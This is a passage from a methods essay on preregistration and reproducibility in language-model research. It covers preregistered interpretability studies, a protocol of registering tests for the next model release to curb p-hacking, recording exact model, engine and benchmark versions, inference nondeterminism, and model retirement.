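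The second gate required that edits to the training text not damage unrelated grammatical skills. When Li and Sreedhar changed 64.5% of the pronouns, the model lost the rule in all three runs, as they had predicted. But in two of the runs it also became worse at choosing between "a" and "an", so they recorded the prediction as unscoreable rather than passed. In all, 22 predictions passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable, two because of this edit and six because a measurement was invalid.

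Li and Sreedhar also set a failure condition for each of seven groups of predictions, and the results met two of them. The first was for a prediction about the sign of the internal preference, which assumed that every web run would end below 50% accuracy. One run ended at 77%, which refuted the claim about every run but did not affect the evidence on timing.

The second triggered condition led to the paper's main finding. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding supporting sentences would bring the rule back. They tried densities up to three times the level at which the rule survives in the children's stories, and no run recovered. About a third of the new sentences had arrived after the rule was already lost, so they registered an amendment and reran the experiment with all of them placed earlier, which also failed. In one run the model followed the rule for as long as the extra sentences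 continued, then lost it again. Their conclusion that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore is more believable because they had predicted otherwise.

The five untriggered conditions are weaker evidence than they appear. One belonged to a theory about how much support a rule needs. Both of the theory's predictions about how the rules would rank failed, but its failure condition was not triggered because it required the two rules with the least support to survive while the two with the most support were lost. Another condition could not be triggered because too few runs had passed the measurement gate. A count of untriggered conditions is therefore hard to interpret without checking what would have triggered each one.

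Li and Sreedhar ran the same test items on public checkpoints of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and of the one-billion-parameter OLMo, all trained by other groups. Every model learned the rule early, and the smaller ones then lost it. As predicted, smaller Pythia models tended to lose more of it (a rank correlation of 0.89 across the five sizes), and the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. Two of the four registered predictions for these models failed, one of them by only 0.008. The results from the public models make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to the one model Li and Sreedhar trained themselves. They don't test the proposed cause, because nobody edited the public models' training data.

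This is a workshop paper, and all its interventions were on a very small model. The registration is in the authors' own repository, so readers have to trust them for its date, and the public checkpoints were available before they registered. The paper also reports its three main web runs inconsistently. One table labels the rule "unstable" in all three, meaning that its score was still changing when training stopped, while another counts them as cases of a rule that was learned and then displaced.

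Li and Sreedhar have prepared a better test. They trained 18 more runs and registered two predictions about them, but have not yet looked at the results. A run takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, so other groups could also repeat the work.

### Bars that cannot fail, and modules that do nothing

A threshold set in advance is useful only if the claim could miss it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested a description of a 104,448-parameter network that tracks nested brackets, using four numerical bars:

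| What the description has to match | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| Its weights | Largest squared error below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| The effects of patching single components | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by mathematical identity |
| The effects of ablating single components | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by mathematical identity |

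McCann built the description from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. The original plan used a standard approximation to predict the effects of patching, but it did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions must equal the measured effect, apart from small numerical errors. McCann discloses this and treats the three passes as sanity checks, but calls a change to the training procedure "the project's one deviation" from the plan, although the paper also reports changes to the prediction method and to how the description was built.

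The thresholds were more informative when McCann applied them to other networks trained on the same task, where the correlations fell short at only 0.52–0.69. This failure led to the paper's main hypothesis, that separately trained networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. McCann then found the same kind of rotation in nine Pythia models.

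Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, had an easier question to answer because they were auditing ordinary software. They examined an agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace", and asked whether the value each module computes ever affects the system's output. The values from 18 modules never reach the output. The other seven modules were partial cases, and none of them influenced what the system did next. The "holographic memory" module, for instance, only generates random numbers from a hash of its input.

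Chen and colleagues also preregistered 61 criteria for 12 interventions. Fifty-three were confirmed, five were falsified, two were partly decided and one was ambiguous. That is a much higher success rate than Li and Sreedhar's, but the predictions were less risky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their verdicts could be seen by reading the code. Language-model agents did the initial audit. Nobody measured how consistently the agents judged the modules, although the interventions provided a check on 11 modules.

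The design's best feature is its positive controls. Chen and colleagues repaired two of the faulty modules and tested them again. The planner's success rate rose from 2.8% to 100%, and the other module's error fell by 52%. This shows that their tests could detect a working module. Researchers studying a neural network rarely have such a clear comparison, because they don't have a version in which they know the right mechanism.

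### Whether interpretability is ready for this

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the field as still in its early foundational stages, and some of the evidence above suggests that detailed plans are premature. Researchers can't set a sensible threshold for a measurement they barely understand. McCann's first prediction method did not work. Li and Sreedhar registered a program for counting evidence in the training text, then found that it could not detect any of the girls' names in the web text. A plan can commit a team to a faulty measurement method, and a team worried about failing its own tests may avoid looking for anything unexpected.

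Several researchers regard the possibility of failure as part of what makes an explanation scientific. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of a valid mechanistic explanation. They also value explanations that are "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, meaning that they can't easily be adjusted to fit contrary evidence. Lee and colleagues say that interpretability claims used to evaluate models must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They argue that many current claims fall short because intervening on a supposed feature often affects several behaviours or works on only some inputs.

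This work calls for claims that could fail, which is a weaker demand than preregistration. A team can publish a falsifiable claim without preregistering it. Preregistration adds protection against changing the claim after it has failed.

Requiring a plan only for confirmatory claims removes most of the conflict between preregistration and exploration. A team can explore freely, call the result exploratory and register a test when it wants to make a stronger claim. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into development, selection and test sets, abandoned two methods during development and reported both. Li and Sreedhar analysed individual attention heads after they knew their main results, and labelled the analysis descriptive.

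This answer depends on researchers labelling their work honestly, and readers may ignore the label. If a company files a circuit as an explanation of how its system makes decisions, it is treating the circuit as an established finding, whatever the original paper called it. Mahale's results suggest that another analyst could easily have filed a different circuit. A claim used this way should have passed a test it could have failed.

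A preregistered test can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could represent doctors or men, and an ablation on similar sentences would support both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs. If they claim that the neuron represents doctors, they should name in advance a result that the rival explanation predicts, such as the neuron not activating for a female doctor, and count that result as a failure.

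## Testing on a model that has not been released yet

Most of the plans described so far concern models that the team could already use, so even an outside time stamp can't rule out that the team searched for a working prompt before filing.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register their plan for a model that has not been released yet. The researchers then can't have searched for a prompt that gives the desired result on that model.

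### The protocol

The protocol has four steps:

1. The team develops its whole procedure on current models, trying as many prompts and settings as it likes.
2. It registers the final procedure, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. It waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. It runs the registered procedure on that model, and this run is the confirmatory test.

The team needs a precise eligibility rule, or it could skip a model whose results contradicted its prediction. In their registration, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They excluded versions labelled mini, lite, nano or small, and models built for a special purpose such as coding. If two eligible models were released together, only the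 one OpenRouter listed first counted. They discarded a model if more than half its outputs were still invalid after one retry.

### Two tasks with known answers

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues needed questions on which any positive finding would be false. In the first task, a model labels 100 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference as written by AI or by a human. The reviews date from 2020, before chat models were widely available, so the researchers assumed that none were written by AI. In the second task, the model reads 100 pairs of food diaries, each from one person on two consecutive days, and picks the day with fewer calories. The second day has fewer calories in 50% of the pairs, but a researcher promoting a diet would want a higher figure.

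The researchers tried 11 configurations of each task. Six used different prompts, from a plain question to one that called the dietary intervention promising and gave rules for guessing missing portions. Two kept the plain prompt and changed the decoding parameters. The last three put ten items into each request instead of one. The researchers ran all 11 on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, including six that came out after the researchers had registered the study.

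They counted a combination of model and configuration as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also produced a hack on the next model that gave usable answers:

mitigation rate = hacks that did not recur on the next model / all hacks

| | Hacks | Did not recur | Mitigation rate |
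|---|---|---|---|
| Review task | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Dietary task | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Preregistered run on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The seven hacks in the last row are also counted in the totals above it. They are the configurations that worked on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration. The researchers checked them on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after it.

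Some hacks disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI when it received them in batches of ten, but none when it received them one at a time. A researcher who had registered the batched prompt at that point would have had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which labelled none as AI in either format.

### How many hacks would have disappeared anyway

The observed mitigation rate of 72.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a hack would fail to recur by chance. If a model ignored the food diaries and tossed a fair coin for each pair, it would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100, and so produce a hack, in about 31% of runs. After a run that produced a hack, the next run would have about a 69% chance of not producing one, which is only slightly below the observed rate.

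This comparison is rough for three reasons. Every model received the same 100 pairs, so a pair that misled one model may have misled the next, which would make hacks recur more often than they would with coin tosses. Models also differ in which day they tend to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the second day more than half the time in seven of its eight usable configurations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of its 11. Finally, a model that read the diaries accurately would stay closer to 50% than a coin does.

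The full results allow a comparison with configurations picked at random instead of with coin flips. In the dietary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations (24%) were hacked, so a random configuration would have avoided a hack about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the configurations that had produced a hack on the previous model. In the review task, 23 of 197 usable combinations (12%) were hacked, so a random configuration would have avoided a hack 88% of the time, compared with 74% for those that had produced one on the previous model.

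So the mitigation rates mostly reflect how rare hacks were. They are still consistent with the protocol removing the advantage of having searched, as intended. In the dietary task, the search gave almost no advantage on the next model, but in the review task it roughly doubled the chance of a false result, from 12% to 26%.

The mitigation rates also don't show that switching to a new model was what removed the hacks. If most dietary hacks were due to luck, the team could have removed them by running the same configuration on the old model with 100 new diary pairs, without waiting for a release. A new model should offer more protection than new diaries when a prompt has a real effect that is peculiar to one model, because that effect would persist when the diaries changed. To measure this extra protection, the researchers would have to rerun each hack on the old model with new diary pairs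 and count how many disappeared. The reported rates don't include this comparison.

Most of the hacks that recurred came from a few configurations. In the dietary task, the prompt with worked examples and the low top-p setting produced 15 of the 44 hacks but 10 of the 12 that recurred. These two configurations may push many models towards the second day, in which case testing on a new model would offer little protection. But a search through 11 configurations will probably turn up some pattern by chance, so this explanation needs a separate test. In the review task, four of the six recurring hacks came from batched prompts on three consecutive models. Because such results are related, the 95% intervals that Thomas and colleagues give (54% to 88% for reviews and 58% to 84% for diets) are probably too narrow.

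### Hacks that were not statistically significant

Most of the dietary hacks would not have counted as findings in an ordinary paper. With 100 answers, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59 choices of the second day, not 53. Only two combinations reached 59%, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (59.09% and 62.90%).

Neither 62.90% nor 59.09% can come from 100 valid answers, because any share of 100 is a whole percentage. The higher figure matches 39 out of 62, which is significant (p = 0.03). The lower figure could be 39 out of 66 or 52 out of 88, and neither is significant at the 5% level. That leaves one significant result among 184 combinations, whereas coin tosses would have produced several. On the next model, GPT 5.3 Chat, the 59.09% result fell to 51% and the 62.90% result fell to 53%. The 53% result is no longer significant, but it still counts as a hack under the study's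 threshold. Two cases are too few to establish a mitigation rate.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they used fixed thresholds instead of p-values, and report that mitigation stayed high at other thresholds unless these were very low, though a higher threshold leaves fewer hacks to follow. They had little choice in the review task, because a p-value makes no sense when the true share is exactly zero. A p-value would make sense in the dietary task, where the study mainly shows what happens to small deviations from 50%. A determined p-hacker would keep searching past 11 configurations until one reached 59%, and the study provides little evidence on whether that result would carry over.

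### Was Grok 4.20 a new model?

People were already using a model called Grok 4.20 when Thomas and colleagues filed their plan on 25 March 2026. They dated the model's release to 31 March, as does OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20*. The earlier use matters because the preregistered run should be the cleanest evidence, and the protocol relies on nobody having been able to try the confirmatory model before the plan existed. xAI had opened a public beta in mid-February, according to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026), and xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.20 as live on 10 March. Oracle's cloud customers could use it from 24 March, the day before the plan was filed, according to Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent in OCI Generative AI* (2026).

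These may not all have been the same snapshot. xAI's *Grok 4.20* lists "grok-4.20" and several beta names as aliases of one snapshot, numbered 0309, and Oracle gives the same number. But an alias can later point to a different snapshot, and OpenRouter lists separate benchmark scores for "0309" and "0309 v2". The version Thomas and colleagues tested could therefore have differed from the one available earlier in March.

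There is no sign that the researchers tried Grok 4.20 before registering, and they followed their own rule, which was based on availability on OpenRouter. But readers have to trust that they didn't try it earlier, as with an ordinary preregistration, and the protocol was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Their result doesn't depend on Grok 4.20, however. None of the seven hacks recurred on the next model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April. Choosing GPT 5.4 as the starting point doesn't seem to have helped either, although the plan had not listed it among the pilot models. None of the five hacks from GPT 5.3 Chat, released two days earlier, recurred on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, these figures are imprecise. Even if the original seven hacks were independent, the 95% interval for six out of seven would run from about 49% to 97%.

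An eligibility rule should therefore specify whose release date counts. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives a release date of 14 April, so the possible dates for this model span about two months. The safest rule is to use the first day anyone outside the developer could query the model, including in a beta, and to exclude any model already available when the team registers. Researchers who work for a developer or test its models before release would also have to declare that access.

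### Ways around the protocol

A dishonest researcher could choose the configuration strategically instead of at random. Thomas and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, registering either the configuration with the highest value on the latest model or the one that had produced the most hacks so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more in both tasks. They also tested a researcher who registers only one provider's models, hoping that they share the same quirks. The rate was at least 50% for every provider, but some of those figures are based on very few hacks.

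Registering many plans and reporting only the one that worked would be more effective. In the dietary task, 15 of the 18 models that gave usable results had at least one hack, so a researcher who had secretly registered all 11 configurations would have found a hack on most new models. Registries can make this harder. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, AsPredicted uses algorithms to flag plans that are too similar. It also bundles plans for similar studies registered within days of each other, so a reader who opens one finds links to the rest. Someone who spread the plans over several registries might still escape notice.

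Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one hack, which a researcher free to search could have found.

### True effects and waiting time

A protocol that made every finding disappear would have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survive. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day really was lower in 55% of them, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. At each level, they measured how often an effect that appeared on one model also appeared on the next, and compared that rate with how often it reappeared when they ran the same model again on resampled pairs.

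The two detection rates were similar, and their 95% intervals overlapped at every level. This suggests that switching models reduces statistical power only slightly, if at all, though overlapping intervals don't rule out a modest loss. The check also used the lenient 53% threshold. If the true share were 60% and the model judged every pair correctly, a sample of 100 would reach 53% about 94% of the time, but it would reach the 59% needed for an ordinary significance test only about 62% of the time. A team using such a test would therefore need more than 100 items to detect an effect of that size reliably.

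The wait for a new model is usually short. For a plan registered on a random day in the study period, the median wait was 10.3 days and the mean was 14.5. The longest gap was 49 days, from 17 December 2025 to 4 February 2026. These figures depend on accepting models from four providers. A team that accepted only Google models would have faced gaps of 29, 64 and 89 days between the four eligible releases. xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 at intervals of 35 and 40 days in the summer of 2026. The wait also grows if the next model gives no usable answers, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash in the dietary task.

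### Which claims can wait for the next model

The protocol suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. A claim about how many peer reviews AI wrote should not depend on which competent model labelled them, so in principle the team loses nothing by switching to a newer one.

Testing on an unreleased model may sacrifice some assurance about accuracy. A team that has checked an older model's labels against those of human experts must replace that model with one that nobody has checked. The team can address this by registering a validity gate, such as requiring the new model to agree with the experts on 90% of a separate set of items. The gate would also help catch errors that the old and new models share, such as mistaking formal writing for AI writing.

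The protocol doesn't suit a claim about one named model. If the professor team claims that a particular model defers to experts, testing the next model can't confirm or refute that, because the two may behave differently. The team would do better to test the named model again on new questions. If the claim is about chat models in general, the next release is a fair additional test, though it adds only one model to the sample.

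Claims about a model's internals are even harder to carry over to a new model. A pattern at layer 14 of one network has no exact counterpart in another, and researchers can't inspect the weights of a new closed model. Researchers who train their own networks can use a new training run as the nearest equivalent to an unreleased model. Li and Sreedhar do this with the 18 runs whose results they have not yet looked at. The protocol also can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because a test on the next model would come too late.

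## Recording exactly which model and benchmark were tested

A plan can commit a team to a specific model only if readers can identify that model, as the confusion over Grok 4.20 showed. How precisely the team can specify the model depends on whether they run it themselves or send requests to someone else's servers.

### Models the team runs itself

With an open-weight model, the team can record the exact files. Sites such as Hugging Face keep each model in a repository whose owner can replace the files at any time, so the team should note the identifier of the revision it downloaded as well as the repository's name. It should also record a hash of each weight file. If the repository later disappears, anyone with another copy can use the hashes to check that their files match the ones the team used.

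The same weights can behave differently if the input text is processed differently. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template adds the markers that show who is speaking. Both usually come with the weights, but the software that runs the model may override them.

The software that runs a model, called an inference engine, can affect benchmark scores more than most researchers assume. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on up to six engines, keeping each model's weights, decoding parameters and hardware the same. On school-level maths problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% with Hugging Face's own engine and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular alternative.

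Two of Ollama's defaults explained much of that gap. It added an extra start-of-text marker to every prompt, even when the researchers set it to leave prompts unchanged, and it applied a penalty for repeated words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. A paper that reported only "temperature 0" would have left out both defaults. Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. Some came from prefix caching, in which the engine reuses earlier computations when two prompts begin the same way.

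Switching from Hugging Face's engine to another changed the models' order in only one of 20 comparisons, and the two models that swapped places had similar scores.

Many papers lack the detail needed to check for such problems. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 conference papers from 2023–2025 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves, using a language model to identify the papers and checking a sample by hand. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers without code named the engine, and about 63% of the 6,098 with a GitHub repository specified the software environment.

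The team also needs to record the number format. Most engines use 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones but round more coarsely. Quantization stores the weights in eight bits or fewer. A poor choice of format can break a model. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, had to discard every result from Google's Gemma-3-4B in fp16, one of the two common 16-bit formats, because the model's activations exceeded the largest number fp16 can hold.

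*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of caching, is a good example of recording software and hardware. It gives the exact commit of one engine, the version of the other, and each machine's graphics card and driver. When the researchers moved to a third machine with a newer driver, they repeated two earlier runs of 80 tasks and confirmed that every token matched.

### Models behind an API

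A team that uses a hosted model can't inspect its files, so it can record only what it requested and what the provider returned. The team should request a dated version instead of an alias. Anthropic's *all models* describes aliases ending in "-latest" that move to each new snapshot.

A model name without a date isn't always an alias. According to Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but from the 4.6 generation onwards, a name such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to one fixed snapshot. Researchers therefore have to look up each provider's naming rule. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a request that converts an alias to the underlying model name. A team can run this request on the day of the experiment and save the result.

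The provider can also change the system around a fixed model. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help users notice such changes. tianpan.co's *the deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026) notes that OpenAI promises only that outputs "will mostly be identical" when the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. The team should still save the fingerprint, because a change halfway through an experiment could explain a difference between its two halves.

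The record should also include the system prompt, settings and access dates from the plan. A chat app is a poor choice for an experiment because the provider may add its own system prompt and change it without notice.

Open-weight models are harder to identify when someone else hosts them. Li, He and colleagues argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) that users of a hosted open-weight model are using a service that differs between providers and changes over time. A router such as OpenRouter may also send each request to a different host.

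Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so choosing one host would not have solved the problem. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, the labels never changed.

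Poor hosting can also undermine a published finding. Arun Jose's 2025 NeurIPS paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often filled their written reasoning with random words and nonsensical phrases. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist used the saved R1 files to show that OpenRouter had sent every request to one host, although the configuration named two. Other hosts produced much more readable reasoning, and Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results. The blogger could trace the problem this way only because Jose had saved more than the scores.

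Pape and colleagues recommend recording the host for each request and whether the router could switch to another host. The table shows how the professor team could record its study on a fictional open-weight model and on a hosted one.

| | Inadequate record | Complete record, own hardware | Complete record, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Example-8B" or "Claude Sonnet" | example-org/Example-8B-Chat, full revision identifier, hash of every weight file | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 |
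| Input | "We asked the model to reconsider" | All messages, tokenizer hash, chat template | All messages, including the system prompt |
| Settings | "Temperature 0" | Temperature 0, no repetition penalty, 500 tokens, seed 42 | Temperature 0, 500 tokens, other settings left at their defaults |
| Number format | Missing | bf16, no quantization | Unknown |
| Software | "vLLM" or "the API" | vLLM 0.11.0, PyTorch 2.8.0, one request at a time, prefix caching off | API version 2023-06-01, version of the client library |
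| Hardware | "A GPU" | One RTX 4090, driver 580.126.20 | Unknown |
| Dates | "2026" | 12–14 May 2026 | 12–14 May 2026, with the time of each request |
| Saved results | Average score | Every output and its score | Every raw response, with the model name and request identifier it contained |

The "unknown" entries belong in the record, because they tell readers what could have changed without the team noticing.

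### Why a fixed version can give different answers

Answers vary at higher temperatures because the model samples at random. Even at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always give the same answer, answers often differ because computers round the results of their calculations.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

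Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Khatri measured how often this happens in three smaller models by changing only the batch size, between 4, 8 and 16, and comparing the tokens the models chose:

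| Number format | Different first token | Different tokens by the 20th |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 2.1% of prompts | 25% |
| fp16 (two models) | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| fp32 | 0% | 0% |

The prompts in this experiment were raw text, such as film reviews and spam messages, so the rates could differ in a chat experiment. The rates are still high enough that researchers shouldn't expect identical answers from an API at temperature zero.

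In the same experiment, probes trained on the model's activations changed only 0.076% of their classifications between runs when the model read the same prompt, but 12.9% once it had generated different text. A team that studies activations during generation should therefore save the generated text so that others can feed it back through the model.

Researchers can remove the effect of batch size with software that always adds numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. The software is slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, another engine, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why providers largely limit the technique to debugging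 and verification.

Sending one request at a time also removes the effect of batch size, but prefix caching can still change the answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested this on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. Repeated runs without caching matched token for token in all ten configurations. Turning caching on changed a Qwen model's outputs in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at 4-bit.

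These differences don't necessarily affect a study's conclusions. In a separate test on maths problems, caching made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. An average over hundreds of questions may barely change, but a claim based on one striking transcript could depend on how busy the server was.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known study of a model that changed while keeping the same name, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

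The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". This suggests that the models' default guess had changed rather than their mathematical ability.

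Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about what guessing would give. This fairer test still showed a drop, though a much smaller one than the original. Even this drop could reflect a change in how the model responded to that prompt, since the March version was more likely to work through the steps. The researchers could compare the versions only because OpenAI offered both under dated names.

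### Telling from outside which model is running

Researchers can check whether a service is running the model it advertises by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried such a test on quantized, fine-tuned and replaced models.

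Partial replacement is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the term "dilution" for when a service sends only some requests to a cheaper model. If 5% of requests go to the cheaper model and an auditor sends 20 prompts, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none reaches it.

Auditors also risk accusing honest providers, because the same weights can give different answers with another engine or number format. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate set-ups instead of one trusted copy. Its test counts as valid only if it wrongly flags each honest provider in the evaluation no more than 10% of the time and stays within that limit in at least 16 of 20 recalibrations.

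Bo Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested a clue that is much easier to collect, the prompt token count that many services report. Related models often use the same tokenizer, so their counts for any text should differ only by a constant, such as the length of a hidden system prompt. Chen sent 30 texts to pairs of models and scored each pair by the share of texts with the most common difference. For example, if one model's count was seven tokens higher than the other's for 24 of the 30 texts, the pair would score 0.8.

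The method completely separated related from unrelated pairs in a development set of 12. The six pairs from the same family scored at least 0.79, and the six unrelated pairs scored at most 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725, recorded a hash of the file that contained it, and then tested 12 new pairs.

Only six of the new pairs gave usable results. The others failed a validity check, mostly because services refused requests or left out the token counts. The method recognised two of the four usable same-family pairs. It correctly cleared both unrelated pairs, but two cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well (the 95% interval for correctly clearing an unrelated pair runs from 34% to 100%). The main hypothesis, that token counts can identify a model's family, failed.

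One of the missed pairs was DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, tested under dated version names. The pair had scored 0.79 in development under undated names, above the threshold, but scored only 0.43 under the dated ones. Chen couldn't determine the cause, which might have been a change of tokenizer, template or host. Without the frozen threshold and the new pairs, the study would have reported a method with 100% accuracy.

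Outside tests can warn researchers that something has changed, but they can't yet replace a record from the provider. A dishonest service could falsify its token counts.

### One name, several checkpoints

One name can also cover several versions of a model that is still being trained before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks known as cyber ranges. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.37), so these results alone don't show that the later checkpoint was better at hacking. But the checkpoints had different weights, and a report that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would make the results look like two measurements of one model. A safety decision based on the earlier checkpoint's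 result might not apply to the version that customers received.

Some developers of open-weight models label and publish their checkpoints. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, named by training step. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of its OLMo models together with their training data. Researchers can use these checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, as Li and Sreedhar did with their pronoun rule, and to examine the data the model had been trained on by then. They can also form a hypothesis on some checkpoints and test it on others. Pythia's default download is the last checkpoint, so a team that used an earlier one needs to report its training step.

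Interpretability researchers have another reason to name the checkpoint. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features from the activations of one set of weights. If the developer trains the model further, a feature that responded to users claiming expertise might start responding to any confident user, or stop affecting the answers. McCann found evidence that separately trained networks can compute the same function in rotated internal coordinates, in which case a dictionary from one would not fit the other at all.

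A dictionary may still work after light fine-tuning, but this has to be checked. The team can measure how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations, then repeat the key interventions on that model. Khatri's stable probes don't show that a dictionary will still work after fine-tuning, because the weights in that experiment changed only through rounding.

### Benchmarks change too

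A score should be reported with the benchmark's version as well as the model's, because corrections can change the score. METR's January 2026 table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. In March, a correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower 320 minutes to 256, so researchers who compare one model's old value with another's corrected value could mistake the correction for a difference between the models.

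In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems when it launched and has 43 in the new version. A model's score could therefore change between versions even if the model gave the same answers.

The results for ARC-AGI-3 changed within weeks of its launch. The March version of ARC Prize's paper lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model, with 0.37%, while the April revision lists Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Two papers could therefore cite the launch results accurately but name different leading models because they used different versions.

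A team can avoid most of this confusion by recording the benchmark's revision, a hash of the question file and the version of the scoring script. Khatri, for example, pinned every dataset to a repository revision. The team should also keep the model's answer to each question. When someone corrects the benchmark, the team can rescore the saved answers to questions whose wording hasn't changed and rerun the model only on the rest.

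## Keeping the evidence after a model is withdrawn

A precise record identifies a model but doesn't keep it available. The hosted model in the example record, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, stopped accepting requests on 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A reader who tried to repeat the May experiment in December would get an error message, even with the exact model name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for gpt-4-0125-preview, Vaccaro's example of a properly named model.

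### How often retirement gets in the way

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted how many biomedical papers rely on models that are soon retired. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for studies published since 2022 that used a named language model. They used GPT-4o to extract the model names from the abstracts, then compared publication dates with retirement dates for the 50 most-used models.

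They found 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell no later than two years after publication. In 2.9%, the developer had already withdrawn the model when the paper came out.

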